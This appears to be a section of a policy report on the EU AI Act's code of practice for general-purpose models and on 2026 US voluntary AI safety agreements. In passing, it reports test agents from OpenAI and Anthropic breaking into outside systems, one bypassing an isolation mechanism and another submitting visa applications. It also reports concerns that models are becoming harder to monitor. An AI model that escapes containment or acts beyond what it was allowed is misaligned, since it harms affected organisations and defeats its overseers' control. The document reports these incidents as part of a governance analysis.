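The need for the companies' signatures probably explains more of the concessions than the workshops do. The code was voluntary and would have been nearly useless if they hadn't signed, which gave them an advantage that no meeting format could remove. One civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that the drafters wanted to give the companies "enough to get them to sign". Still, "capture" is too strong a word, because a captured process is unlikely to have produced compulsory outside testing or firmer opt-out rules in the last round.

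### Who signed

The day after the code was published, Meta, Google and OpenAI were still undecided, according to Agence Europe's *Following publication of code of practice on AI models, sector’s major players*. Google and OpenAI later signed, as did Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. Mistral never published the framework it promised at Seoul, but the code now commits it to giving the AI Office a framework if any of its models poses systemic risk.

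Meta refused to sign. Its policy chief, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act, much the same objection Meta had raised to the second draft. The chairs had since removed the dataset checks and softened the list of risks, but these concessions were evidently not enough. xAI, which signed only one chapter, said it supported AI safety but considered the copyright provisions an overreach and other parts of the rules harmful to innovation.

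In September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 full signatories besides xAI, down from 28 earlier. Eight small organisations, including Accexible, Lawise and Virtuo Turing, have disappeared from the list, and the Commission gives no reason on its current page. AI Studio Delta has joined. All the large developers that signed are still listed, but Meta is still absent, as are the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai.

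## Is the EU code enforceable, and has it been enforced?

The European Commission can't fine a company for breaking the code, but since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine one for breaking the AI Act, and following the code is the simplest way to show compliance. The Commission has sent formal questions to more than 30 companies, but by late November no fine or finding of a breach had become public.

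### The duties are law, and the code is one way to meet them

Article 53 of the AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation, inform businesses that build products on the model, adopt a policy for respecting EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the content used for training. Open-source developers are exempt from the first two requirements unless their model poses systemic risk. Article 55 also requires providers of models with systemic risk to test them, including through adversarial testing, to assess and reduce the risks, to report serious incidents, and to protect the models and their physical infrastructure.

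The Act states these duties in a few lines each. The code adds details the Act leaves out, such as how long outside testers should have with a model and how many days a company has to report an incident. Under Article 56, the AI Office must encourage such codes, and Articles 53 and 55 let a provider rely on one to demonstrate compliance until an official European standard is available. A provider that doesn't follow the code must show the Commission some other adequate way of meeting the same duties. Meta refused to sign, but it has the same legal duties as Google, which signed.

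The code's three chapters cover all these duties except the training summary. Every provider has to fill in a separate AI Office template for that summary, according to the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content*. A published summary is therefore evidence that a company is following the law, but little evidence that it is following the code.

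The Commission and the AI Board found the code adequate in August 2025, but that finding doesn't guarantee that a company following the code complies with the law. Under the Act, only a harmonised standard, which a European standards body writes at the Commission's request, creates a legal presumption of compliance. The Commission could still decide that a signatory carried out a measure badly.

### What a company gains by signing and risks by breaking the code

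The European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) presents simpler supervision as the main benefit of signing. The Commission said it would focus on monitoring whether signatories adhere to the code, which should make enforcement more predictable and reduce paperwork. It has also warned companies that don't sign to expect more requests for information, since the AI Office will know less about how they work.

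Article 101 does not list breaking the code as a ground for a fine. The Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently infringes the Act, ignores a formal request for information, gives an incorrect or misleading answer, refuses access to a model or fails to carry out a measure the Commission has requested.

A signatory might give outside testers five days with a new model, although the code suggests at least 20 business days for most tests. If the company can show that it assessed the risks properly by other means, it has broken its commitment but not the law, so the Commission can't fine it for the short test. However, the company loses the benefit of simpler supervision on that point and has to defend its own method to officials who now have a reason to look closely. The table sets out the possibilities.

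| What the company does | Has it broken a commitment? | Consequence under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Signs and follows the code | No | A recognised way to show compliance |
| Signs, breaks the code, meets the duty another way | Yes | No fine, but it must justify its method |
| Signs, breaks both the code and the duty | Yes | Possible order or fine |
| Doesn't sign, meets the duty another way | No | No fine, but it must justify its method |
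| Doesn't sign, fails to meet the duty | No | Possible order or fine |

A signatory that departs from the code is therefore in roughly the same legal position as a company that never signed, though its reputation may suffer more because it broke a promise. Signing can also help a company facing a fine, since Article 101 requires the Commission to take commitments under a code into account when it sets the amount. The Commission has said this could lead to a smaller fine.

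In practice the code probably has more force than its legal status suggests. The Act requires "adequate" protection but doesn't specify what that means, and the code is the only detailed interpretation the Commission has endorsed. Officials judging a company's own method will naturally compare it with the code, even if the company never signed.

Some of the code also needs interpreting before anyone can enforce it. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) examines a commitment on who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk, which the code divides into oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The report uses lawyers' methods for interpreting statutes, such as looking at a provision's wording and purpose, and ends with a detailed checklist. A company could have signed in good faith in 2025 without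 knowing exactly what this commitment required. The checklist may be useful, since SaferAI found company frameworks especially weak on governance.

### A year without fines

The duties on general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. When it published the code, it said it would treat signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith, and would work with them on full compliance. This was less of an advantage than it sounds, because the Commission could not fine any company that year, including those that had refused to sign.

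The AI Office spent the year helping companies with implementation, receiving information and holding what it calls technical compliance dialogues, according to WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's news service. It still prefers to start with these informal talks, and has said they may intensify. It may use its formal powers if the talks don't resolve its concerns. Much of the supervision will therefore happen in private, and the office may be scrutinizing a company even when there is no public case.

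Providers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Pinsent Masons, another law firm, notes that training summaries have a limited exception for providers of older models who can't supply some of the information despite their best efforts. Developers replace their leading models within months, so most of the models that pose the greatest risks today are too new to benefit from the delay.

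### How large could a fine be?

The maximum fine is 3% of a company's annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission could fine a hypothetical start-up with a turnover of €100 million up to €15 million, or 15% of its turnover, because 3% would be only €3 million. It could fine a hypothetical large developer with a turnover of €40 billion up to 3%, or €1.2 billion.

The two limits are equal at a turnover of €500 million. Below that, the maximum fine stays at €15 million, which is a larger share of turnover for smaller firms. The Commission must consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted, and keep the fine proportionate, so a start-up that submits one document late is unlikely to pay close to €15 million.

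In serious cases the Commission can also require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, which could be worse for Firm B than a fine. If Firm B earned a fifth of its turnover in the EU, mostly from one model, losing that model's European sales for a year could cost it several billion euros. But the Commission would find such an order much harder to use, because it would also hurt European businesses that had built products on the model.

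### The first questions

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after gaining its powers. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that they went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. The requests were titled "Simple request for information", which a lawyer whose firm represents providers in the EU found a little misleading. According to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the office expected companies to have already worked out which rules applied to them, drafted their documents, appointed a representative, and either signed the code or found another way to comply with its three chapters.

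The expectation about the chapters gives the code some influence over companies that never signed it. They can choose their own methods, but in practice they have to explain them under the code's headings.

Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about their duties under Article 55. Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, which draws on an interview with technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen, describes questions about how companies stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. In October, Virkkunen added that the security questions covered whether models run in environments they can't break out of (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

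The Commission sent questions about copyright to more than 30 companies. According to Euractiv, it chose developers that had not published the training-data form or had not answered its informal questions. The safety questions did not go to every provider either. Virkkunen explained that the office had already been in close contact with some of them in recent months. The Commission did not name the recipients, so outsiders can't compare how it treated signatories and non-signatories.

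Companies have to answer the Commission's questions. If one doesn't, the Commission can send a second request and then fine it. WSGR Data Advisor says an inaccurate answer can also lead to a fine. This differs substantially from the White House and summit promises. Google could wait five months before naming the outside testers of Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it would risk a penalty if it ignored the same question from the AI Office.

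### OpenAI, Anthropic and the summer's incidents

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing broke into outside organisations' computer systems. Both companies told the Commission before the news was public, according to a report carried by Euronext, and an official said the Commission would see whether it needed to follow up more formally. The companies also supplied documents voluntarily. The AI Office judged these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to Constantin, who cites Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

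In November the Commission asked the two companies for more information. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. The Commission evidently doesn't trust that it has heard about every incident, since it had to ask how many occurred. The Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts that advises the office, had raised the same worry in October.

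None of this is a finding that either company broke the Act, and in late November the Commission was still gathering information. Three campaign groups and think tanks, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, have urged EU leaders to ensure that evaluations, fines and removal from the market follow if necessary. The Commission took about two years to fine the social network X under the EU's law on online platforms, so the absence of a fine after four months is weak evidence about what it will do.

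### Does the Act cover a model that is still under test?

The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) summarises Euronews' reporting on the resulting dispute. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, said the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He thought it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an agent that escapes from a test as one its developer has put into service.

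The Act's definitions support this reading. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a legal analysis on a Chinese technology site, notes that the definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are on the market. A provider is defined as someone who places a model on the market. Together, these definitions suggest that the duties to test models, secure them and report incidents begin only when a model is released. The analysis criticizes legislators for picturing a finished product, when the models that caused trouble were still in internal testing.

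The Commission takes a broader view. "We won't enforce in the testing phase," an official told Euronews, but argued that the Act does apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The official said this had happened with Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models that was one of the organisations affected. The platform operates worldwide, and the incident also affected customers in the EU. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

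The Act's recitals, the explanatory passages before its articles, offer the Commission some support. They mention serious incidents caused by a model's "development or use" and call for security throughout a model's lifecycle. But recitals guide interpretation and can't create duties that the articles exclude, so a court might not accept an argument based on them.

The exemption protects work done before a model is on the market, and Euronews reported that the incidents took place before then. But *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that one of the two OpenAI models involved was Sol, which it called the company's flagship. If OpenAI was already selling Sol in the EU when the test took place, it would find it much harder to rely on the exemption for that model.

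Both readings have awkward consequences. Under the narrow reading, the Act offers the least protection while a company is still finding out what a new model can do. Under the Commission's reading, whether the Act applies depends on where an accident does damage, so two companies could run equally careless tests and only the one whose agent happened to reach a European customer would face a fine. A rule about how companies must contain the models they test would be clearer, but legislators would probably have to write it.

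The code goes further than the narrow reading of the Act. Signatories to its safety chapter, among them OpenAI and Anthropic, recognise that they should manage systemic risks throughout a model's life, including during development before its release. If Scannell is right, the Commission could not fine a company that broke this part of the code through careless testing before release, because the company would not have breached the Act. The company's promise under the code would be the only EU commitment on general-purpose models that covered such testing.

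### Can the AI Office check the answers?

Before enforcement began, Virkkunen said in a parliamentary answer that the AI Office employed more than 140 people, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit. Pisonero Hernández said in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that most people in the unit have technical backgrounds, particularly in cyber security. Stan put the unit that evaluates models at 36 people in late July. The difference from Virkkunen's figure may reflect different dates or ways of counting. By either count, the office has roughly one safety specialist for each company that received a request in August.

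That is enough to read documents and ask good follow-up questions. Independently testing the leading models from a dozen companies would take more people or outside help. The office can draw on the Scientific Panel and the EU's cybersecurity agency, and it has appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as its lead scientific adviser. Under the Act, the panel can also formally alert the office to a systemic risk, which gives the office grounds to evaluate a model itself.

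The AI Office has other sources of information besides the companies. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a secure channel for whistleblowers and another for businesses that build on a general-purpose model and suspect its provider of breaking the rules. Staff who know that a company skipped a test can now report it to the office, which can demand the company's records. The office keeps these reports confidential, so the public may never know whether anyone uses the channels.

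A harder problem is that companies define much of what the office has to check, because the code lets each company set its own criteria for acceptable risk. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that the office therefore enforces definitions that it has little power over and can't easily compare. Companies decide what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and they don't have to disclose these as decisions. Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without dictating them.

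The groups that wrote to EU leaders in November also argue that the strictest duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and that the EU therefore needs to be able to verify details such as how much computing power a company used and how its models performed in tests. Hungary has proposed going further by placing EU safety teams inside the companies that build the most advanced models. Inspectors would learn things they could not learn from a questionnaire, although a small team that spent years in a company's offices might become too sympathetic to it.

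### What companies have published

The training summaries are the easiest part of companies' behaviour to measure, because the Act requires every provider to publish one, but they contain little detail. Maynard explains in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal* that for each type of data, such as text or images, a provider ticks one of three size bands and says whether the data came from sources such as public datasets, its own web crawlers or its users. Gemini 3 Pro, one of Google's leading models, and a small open model from Hugging Face both fall into the top band for text. Nobody audits the answers, and there is no central register of summaries.

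Even so, companies were slow to use the template. When Google released Gemini 3 Pro in late 2025, its model card described the training data in broad categories, including datasets Google "acquires or generates in the course of its business operations". Open Future complained in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* that the template was already too weak and that providers should not be free to ignore it. By the time Maynard collected the published forms, shortly before enforcement began, Google had filed one for Gemini 3 Pro and Meta had filed one for its Muse Spark model. Anthropic and Mistral, which had signed the code, had filed none.

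Maynard attributes the gaps mainly to the extra time for older models, but that can't be the whole explanation, because Anthropic's flagship at the time, Fable 5, was too new to qualify. By 7 August 2026, five days after enforcement began, Anthropic and Mistral had published summaries. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), from the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, reported that many other providers had too. The timing suggests that the prospect of fines persuaded some signatories to publish after the legal duty alone had failed to for a year.

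AIAL has since found 80 summaries and graded 64 of them. It also lists 46 other models that it believes should have a summary. The table, taken from AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*, shows the results for nine large developers. Grades range from A+ (highest) to F (lowest).

| Developer | Position on the code | Summaries graded | Transparency | Usefulness | Models with no summary found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
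| Amazon | Signed | 1 | C+ | C+ | 1 |
| Anthropic | Signed | 8 | C to C+ | D+ | 6 |
| Google | Signed | 2 | C+ | C | 14 |
| Microsoft | Signed | 8 | D to C+ | F to C | 1 |
| Mistral | Signed | 5 | C | C | 2 |
| OpenAI | Signed | 6 | C+ | D+ | 4 |
| xAI | Signed the safety chapter only | 2 | C to C+ | C | 0 |
| DeepSeek | Did not sign | 1 | D+ | D+ | 0 |
| Meta | Did not sign | 3 | C | D+ | 0 |

The grades and missing summaries don't distinguish signatories from non-signatories. Meta's grades are the same as those of most of Anthropic's models and slightly below OpenAI's. The six developers that signed the whole code account for 28 of the 46 missing summaries, and Meta for none. Google alone accounts for 14 and releases many models, so the count doesn't show that signing makes a company careless. The list of missing summaries is also preliminary and includes no models from Alibaba, although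 AIAL had found no summary from that company in August.

Developers that make openness part of their identity, such as the French company Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative, got the best grades. AIAL's researchers complained in August that the others were mostly trying to "box-tick" their way out of real compliance. Most providers said they used Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, without saying which version, so a publisher couldn't tell whether its pages were in the data. No provider listed the websites it had crawled, although the template asks for them. The grades reflect the researchers' own reading of the Act, and the AI Office may require less.

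Some summaries also left out the names of the company's crawlers; AIAL cites Mistral's as an example. This is one of the few points where the form overlaps with the code, whose signatories commit to publishing which crawlers they use. Mistral may have published the names elsewhere, but if it hasn't, it has probably broken the code.

The information requests may already have had an effect. In August AIAL could find a summary from only one Chinese provider, MiniMax. Its later list also includes ByteDance, Tencent and DeepSeek, and by then the Commission had written to companies that had not filed the form, including some in Asia. But AIAL says that summaries are very hard to find, so it may have missed some the first time.

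### Safety frameworks, copyright policies and what stays private

Both signatories and non-signatories of the code have published safety frameworks. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the code and have published frameworks, and Meta has published one without signing. Mistral signed but still had no public framework in the summer of 2026, though it may have sent one privately to the AI Office. The frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are older than the code, so the code can't be the reason they exist.

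In July 2026, days before enforcement began, OpenAI explained how its safety, security and transparency work fits the code, according to *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026). Such an account helps outsiders see which practices a company thinks satisfy the code, but a company can match its existing practices to the code's requirements without changing what it does.

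There is no public count of the signatories that have adopted a copyright policy, and neither the Act nor the code requires a company to publish its policy. A rights holder can read a company's training form and check what the company says about its crawlers, but usually can't see the policy that is supposed to connect the two.

Companies send the most important documents only to the AI Office, including their full frameworks, the reports on each model and their answers to the information requests. The public therefore has to trust the office to notice if a company weakens its framework.

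### How much of this is due to the code?

Very little of the public evidence shows an effect of the code separate from the law. Only the Act requires the training summaries. Meta signed none of the code, yet it publishes the summaries and has a safety framework. xAI's summaries are no worse than those of companies that, unlike xAI, signed all three chapters. The surge of summaries around August 2026 followed the introduction of fines, which apply to companies whether or not they signed the code.

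Any effect the code has beyond the Act's is likely to be found in the private documents. The Act requires companies to assess systemic risks and report serious incidents, but only the code makes outside evaluators the default and sets deadlines in days. A signatory that uses outside evaluators and meets those deadlines is doing more than the Act's text requires. The office could compare signatories' reports with Meta's and publish the results without naming companies or revealing their secrets. Until it does, the claim that the code has improved safety practices rests largely on the companies' own accounts.

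One modest sign that the European rules as a whole have changed procedures is that Anthropic wrote its incident-reporting procedure partly to comply with the Act. But OpenAI signed the same code and reported having no such written requirement, so signing alone didn't produce one.

The code may also have made the Act itself easier to enforce, even against companies that refused to sign. It gave officials a detailed list of questions to ask on the day their powers began. Without it, the AI Office would have had to work out what "adequate" testing or security meant while companies disputed each definition.

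### The code on labelling AI-generated content

A second European code covers the labelling of AI-generated content under Article 50 of the Act. Since August 2026, Article 50 has required providers to put machine-readable marks on synthetic text, images, audio and video. It also requires organisations that publish deepfakes to disclose them. The Commission has endorsed the code as an adequate way to meet these duties. As with the first code, a company can use other methods if it can explain and document how they comply.

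The Commission's first list had more than 180 signatories, compared with 21 for the whole of the general-purpose code. The Article 50 duties reach many more businesses, since a company can fall under them without training a model. The requirements may also be easier to accept, because marking content was the White House promise that companies kept best and it doesn't require them to delay a release.

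It is too early to tell whether the signatories label more than other companies. Systems that were on the market before August 2026 had until 2 December to add machine-readable marks. Enforcement is also more scattered. The AI Office supervises systems whose provider also makes the underlying model, and those built into very large platforms and search engines, while national authorities handle most of the rest. Some labeling may therefore depend on how well member states fund their regulators, and the Commission has already reminded governments to give them enough resources.

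## What did the White House and AI companies agree in 2026?

In 2026 several American AI companies agreed to let the government test their models, and six agreed to hire outside auditors to check their safety controls. No federal law requires them to do either. The administration has announced no penalty for companies that break their agreements, although it has other ways to pressure them.

### Testing by agreement

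The oldest of these arrangements dates from August 2024, when the US AI Safety Institute signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. The institute announced that it would get access to each company's major new models before and after release, suggest safety improvements, and work with the companies on better ways to test for risks. By the end of that year, the institute and its British counterpart had tested a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release and published the results.

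The government renamed the institute CAISI in June 2025. The agreements of May 2026 brought the number of developers signed up to five: the original two plus Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

The terms announced in 2024 cover access, research and feedback. They don't oblige a company to wait for the results or act on them, and CAISI can't stop a release. Companies may still use the results. In 2025 OpenAI wrote that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer on the user's behalf, and that the company had fixed them within one business day. OpenAI had an obvious commercial reason to fix them, so a finding that called for a long delay would be a harder test of the arrangement.

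No statute requires a developer to sign such an agreement or stay in it, so in practice either side can end one by no longer cooperating. A company that withdrew would lose free expert testing and perhaps some goodwill in Washington. But the arrangement has survived a change of president, unlike many of President Biden's AI policies.

### A preview before release

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order asking developers to share powerful new models with the government before releasing them. Anthropic's Mythos model did much to prompt the order. The company had kept Mythos from the public because it was so good at finding software vulnerabilities, and this set off the administration's first fears, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026). Trump told his cybersecurity officials to develop tests of how well American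 models could hack critical software and systems.

Stan (2026) reported in *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* that the order took months of infighting and that an earlier draft had a much longer review window. The final version allows up to 30 days, or about 21 working days, which is close to the 20 that the EU code suggests for most outside tests. Because 30 days is the maximum, a company that handed over a model three days before its launch would apparently still be taking part. The order gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

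The administration did have other ways to control releases outside the scheme. SiliconANGLE reports that the administration imposed export controls on Fable, the public version of Mythos, because it feared foreign adversaries would use the model against American companies and infrastructure. It also told OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6. Any company deciding whether to submit its next model would know this, which makes the scheme less voluntary than its terms suggest. It also makes the scheme's effect harder to measure, since a company might share a model mainly to avoid export controls.

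Stan, citing the Financial Times, wrote that officials were also negotiating voluntary standards for model releases in early July. The standards would set benchmarks and timelines and clarify who could use a new model in the United States and abroad. An announcement was reportedly possible within a week. On 3 August, an official confirmed that the administration had finalized its testing framework but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Executives from the leading companies could review a draft at a meeting with the Office of the National Cyber Director the next day.

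On 10 September CBS News reported that the framework was still hidden from the public. Keeping the tests themselves secret may be justified, because a developer could train a model to pass them, but there seems to be less reason to hide which models the framework covers or how long the government has to test them. Model developers also reportedly saw the final EU code before legislators did, but the European Commission then published it.

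### The four points of the September accord

On 29 September Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, also called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. "Super intelligence" here means AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). It is Trump's preferred term, and he ordered federal agencies to use it the same day. The chief executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed, as did OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Elon Musk for xAI. The document is two pages long, including a page of signatures.

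Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks that companies should set up for their most advanced models:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should ensure that models don't hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
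2. An internal team checks that the controls are working as intended and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the people who run the controls and from both sets of auditors, and makes sure the company deals with what they find.

Banks and listed companies have long used a similar structure for their finances. The structure addresses governance, an area where SaferAI found AI companies' safety frameworks especially weak.

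The first point probably adds the least. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) notes that the leading companies already had such controls, which didn't always work. OpenAI had disclosed in August that the model behind the Hugging Face breach had bypassed a mechanism meant to isolate it from the web. Anthropic blamed its own incidents on a misunderstanding, saying it had told Claude that the test environment was a simulation without internet access when the model could get online.

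In both cases the company believed it had contained the model. A second team assigned to check this might have caught the mistake, so the second and third points could be more useful than the first. Much depends on how thorough the checks are, since an auditor who only confirmed that an isolation mechanism existed would have passed OpenAI's.

The accord's controls apply during training as well as deployment, so they cover models still being tested, which the EU's AI Act may not cover. But companies can't be fined for breaching the accord, whereas the European Commission can fine them for breaching the Act.

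### What "morally binding" means

Trump told reporters that the accord was "morally binding" and praised the "tremendous self-policing" he had seen among developers, according to Duball. "Morally binding" has no legal meaning. In practice, a signatory that ignores the accord risks embarrassment and the president's displeasure. That displeasure may matter more than usual, given what the administration had already done to Fable.

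When Trump was asked, in effect, who would deal with misuse, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA. He did not mention the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices and is therefore the agency most likely to act if a company broke a public promise.

As signed, the accord had no deadlines or penalties, named no auditor, set no qualifications for one, and created no new regulatory requirements. The only reports in its four points go to a company's own board committee, so a company can comply without telling the public or the government anything. The text allows that turning the measures into laws or regulations may eventually make sense, and the signatories committed to them regardless.

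### How it compares with 2023

The table compares the accord, as Mascellino describes it, with the White House commitments of 2023.

| Subject | 2023 commitments | 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 7, rising to 16 | 6 |
| Models covered | New models above a stated level of capability | Frontier models, in training and deployment |
| Dangers named | Weapons, hacking, use of tools, bias, self-copying | Cyber, biological and chemical risks, unintended access to systems |
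| Testing | Internal and external red-teaming before release | Internal controls that monitor each model |
| Check on whether the company complies | None | Internal team, outside auditor and board committee |
| Public reporting | Capabilities, limitations and test results | None in the four points |
| Protection of model weights | Yes | None in the four points |
| Marking AI-generated content | Yes | None in the four points |
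| Deadlines | None | None when signed, some added in December |
| Penalty | None | None |

The accord is narrower than the 2023 promises but easier to check in one respect. To score those promises, Wang and colleagues had to decide for themselves what counted as, for example, an empowered trust and safety team. Whether a company has an internal team, an outside auditor and an independent board committee is closer to a yes-or-no question. The substance is still as vague as before, because the accord calls for "robust" internal controls and a company could describe almost any controls that way.

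On paper, the accord is clearly better on verification than the 2023 commitments, which gave nobody the job of checking compliance. But the companies choose and pay the checkers. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, notes that the accord doesn't define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help design a company's controls and then audit them. It could also agree to examine only a small part of the company's work, and customers might mistake a favourable report for an endorsement of the whole. Desai runs a company that sells such assessments and would benefit from stricter rules, but the accord does have this gap. The EU code defines independence.

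The signatories could adopt an existing standard for auditing AI, such as the one a start-up called AIUC has published with input from several AI companies. Desai reports that AIUC now offers its certification together with an established examination of companies' security controls. The offering includes quarterly technical tests of AI agents. The accord does not require signatories to use this standard or any other, so two companies could both truthfully say they had passed an independent audit after very different examinations.

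The accord's coverage is mixed. Only five of the sixteen companies that had taken on the 2023 commitments by July 2024 signed it: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI. Microsoft and Amazon, both among the first seven companies to make the 2023 commitments, did not sign. But xAI, which had stayed out of those commitments, did. The six signatories include the three American developers with the strongest public models, and they are easier to monitor than a group of sixteen.

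The accord dropped the promise of public reporting, which is a loss because in 2023 that promise gave outsiders most of the evidence they had about what companies were doing. The accord's four points don't renew the older promises, but a company that signed both documents may consider them still in force, since the companies said they would keep to them until regulation covered the same issues.

The two documents also came with different plans for what would follow. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #16* reported that the Biden administration was already preparing an executive order in 2023. Saenz's *White House Secures A.I. Safeguard Agreements From Eight Additional Tech Companies* reported that the administration presented that September's signings as a step toward fuller regulation. Trump signed the 2026 accord while opposing federal legislation.

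### The task force and its deadlines

A government task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, follows up on the accord. Trump calls it the Super Intelligence Force. Its first "action" came in October, after an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman cited in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported that the task force told developers to report such incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". This goes beyond the accord the companies signed, whose four points do not require them to report incidents to the government or give the task force a way to punish those that don't.

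The task force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted a charter that gives it 120 days, until about 12 February 2027. It asked the president's council of science advisers for a report on AI risks, including how to keep models under control and who is accountable for them, according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026).

On 3 December the task force met the six signatories (with SpaceX listed in place of xAI, which it now owns), and they agreed on the first deadlines, of which Stan lists five. By 31 December 2026 each company should form its internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards for those controls. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes a White House statement that the companies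 "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet by 31 January to review compliance.

These dates make the accord more enforceable, though only through public embarrassment. A journalist can ask each company on 1 January whether it has hired an auditor. But the roadmap is the only item on the list that a company has to announce, and a company could decline to name its auditor without breaking any commitment. The accord also sets no deadline for completing an audit, so a signatory could meet every deadline before anyone had examined a model's controls.

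*Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) adds that nobody has defined the "critical areas" that the controls are supposed to monitor. It also reports that the companies will now communicate with the task force through the Frontier Model Forum. That may save time, but officials could hear a common industry position in cases where they would learn more from each company separately.

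### The defence and the criticism

Meta's Mark Zuckerberg made the most persuasive case for the accord, calling it a start. "The idea is that this isn't the only thing we will ever do," he told reporters after the signing, according to Duball. The dates added nine weeks later give his case some support. The accord's structure does too, because a company that already has auditors and a board committee would find it easier to comply with a law that required them. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026), Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, also called the accord "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, but argued that it left other questions about governing advanced AI unanswered.

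But people said much the same about the 2023 commitments. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, strongly supported them in *Leading AI Companies Join White House's Voluntary Commitment to Enhance AI Safety* and hoped they would lead to something binding, but three years later the federal government announced another voluntary first step.

Trump defended the accord by saying that AI models are very complex and hard for outsiders to examine. This is an odd argument for an accord whose third point depends on outsiders examining companies' controls. If the companies can find auditors who understand the systems, a regulator could presumably hire such people too, although it might struggle to match their pay.

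Nvidia's Jensen Huang said there was "no conflict between innovation, technology and safety", but there seems to have been some at OpenAI. The New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about the security of its models months before the Hugging Face breach. According to Duball's summary, executives asked in company emails for faster testing, which then went ahead without appropriate security checks. Dario Amodei of Anthropic was more cautious than Huang. He repeated that AI carried "very real risks" and said that how to address them was still under discussion.

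Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that the only way to reduce the risks was through legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers. "Only" is probably too strong, since the fix to ChatGPT Agent reduced a risk without any of these. But Pascal is right that the accord does not change the race. A company that delays a model because of an auditor's warning still bears all the losses from the delay, and its competitors have promised only to run similar checks, not to wait.

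### What it is too early to know

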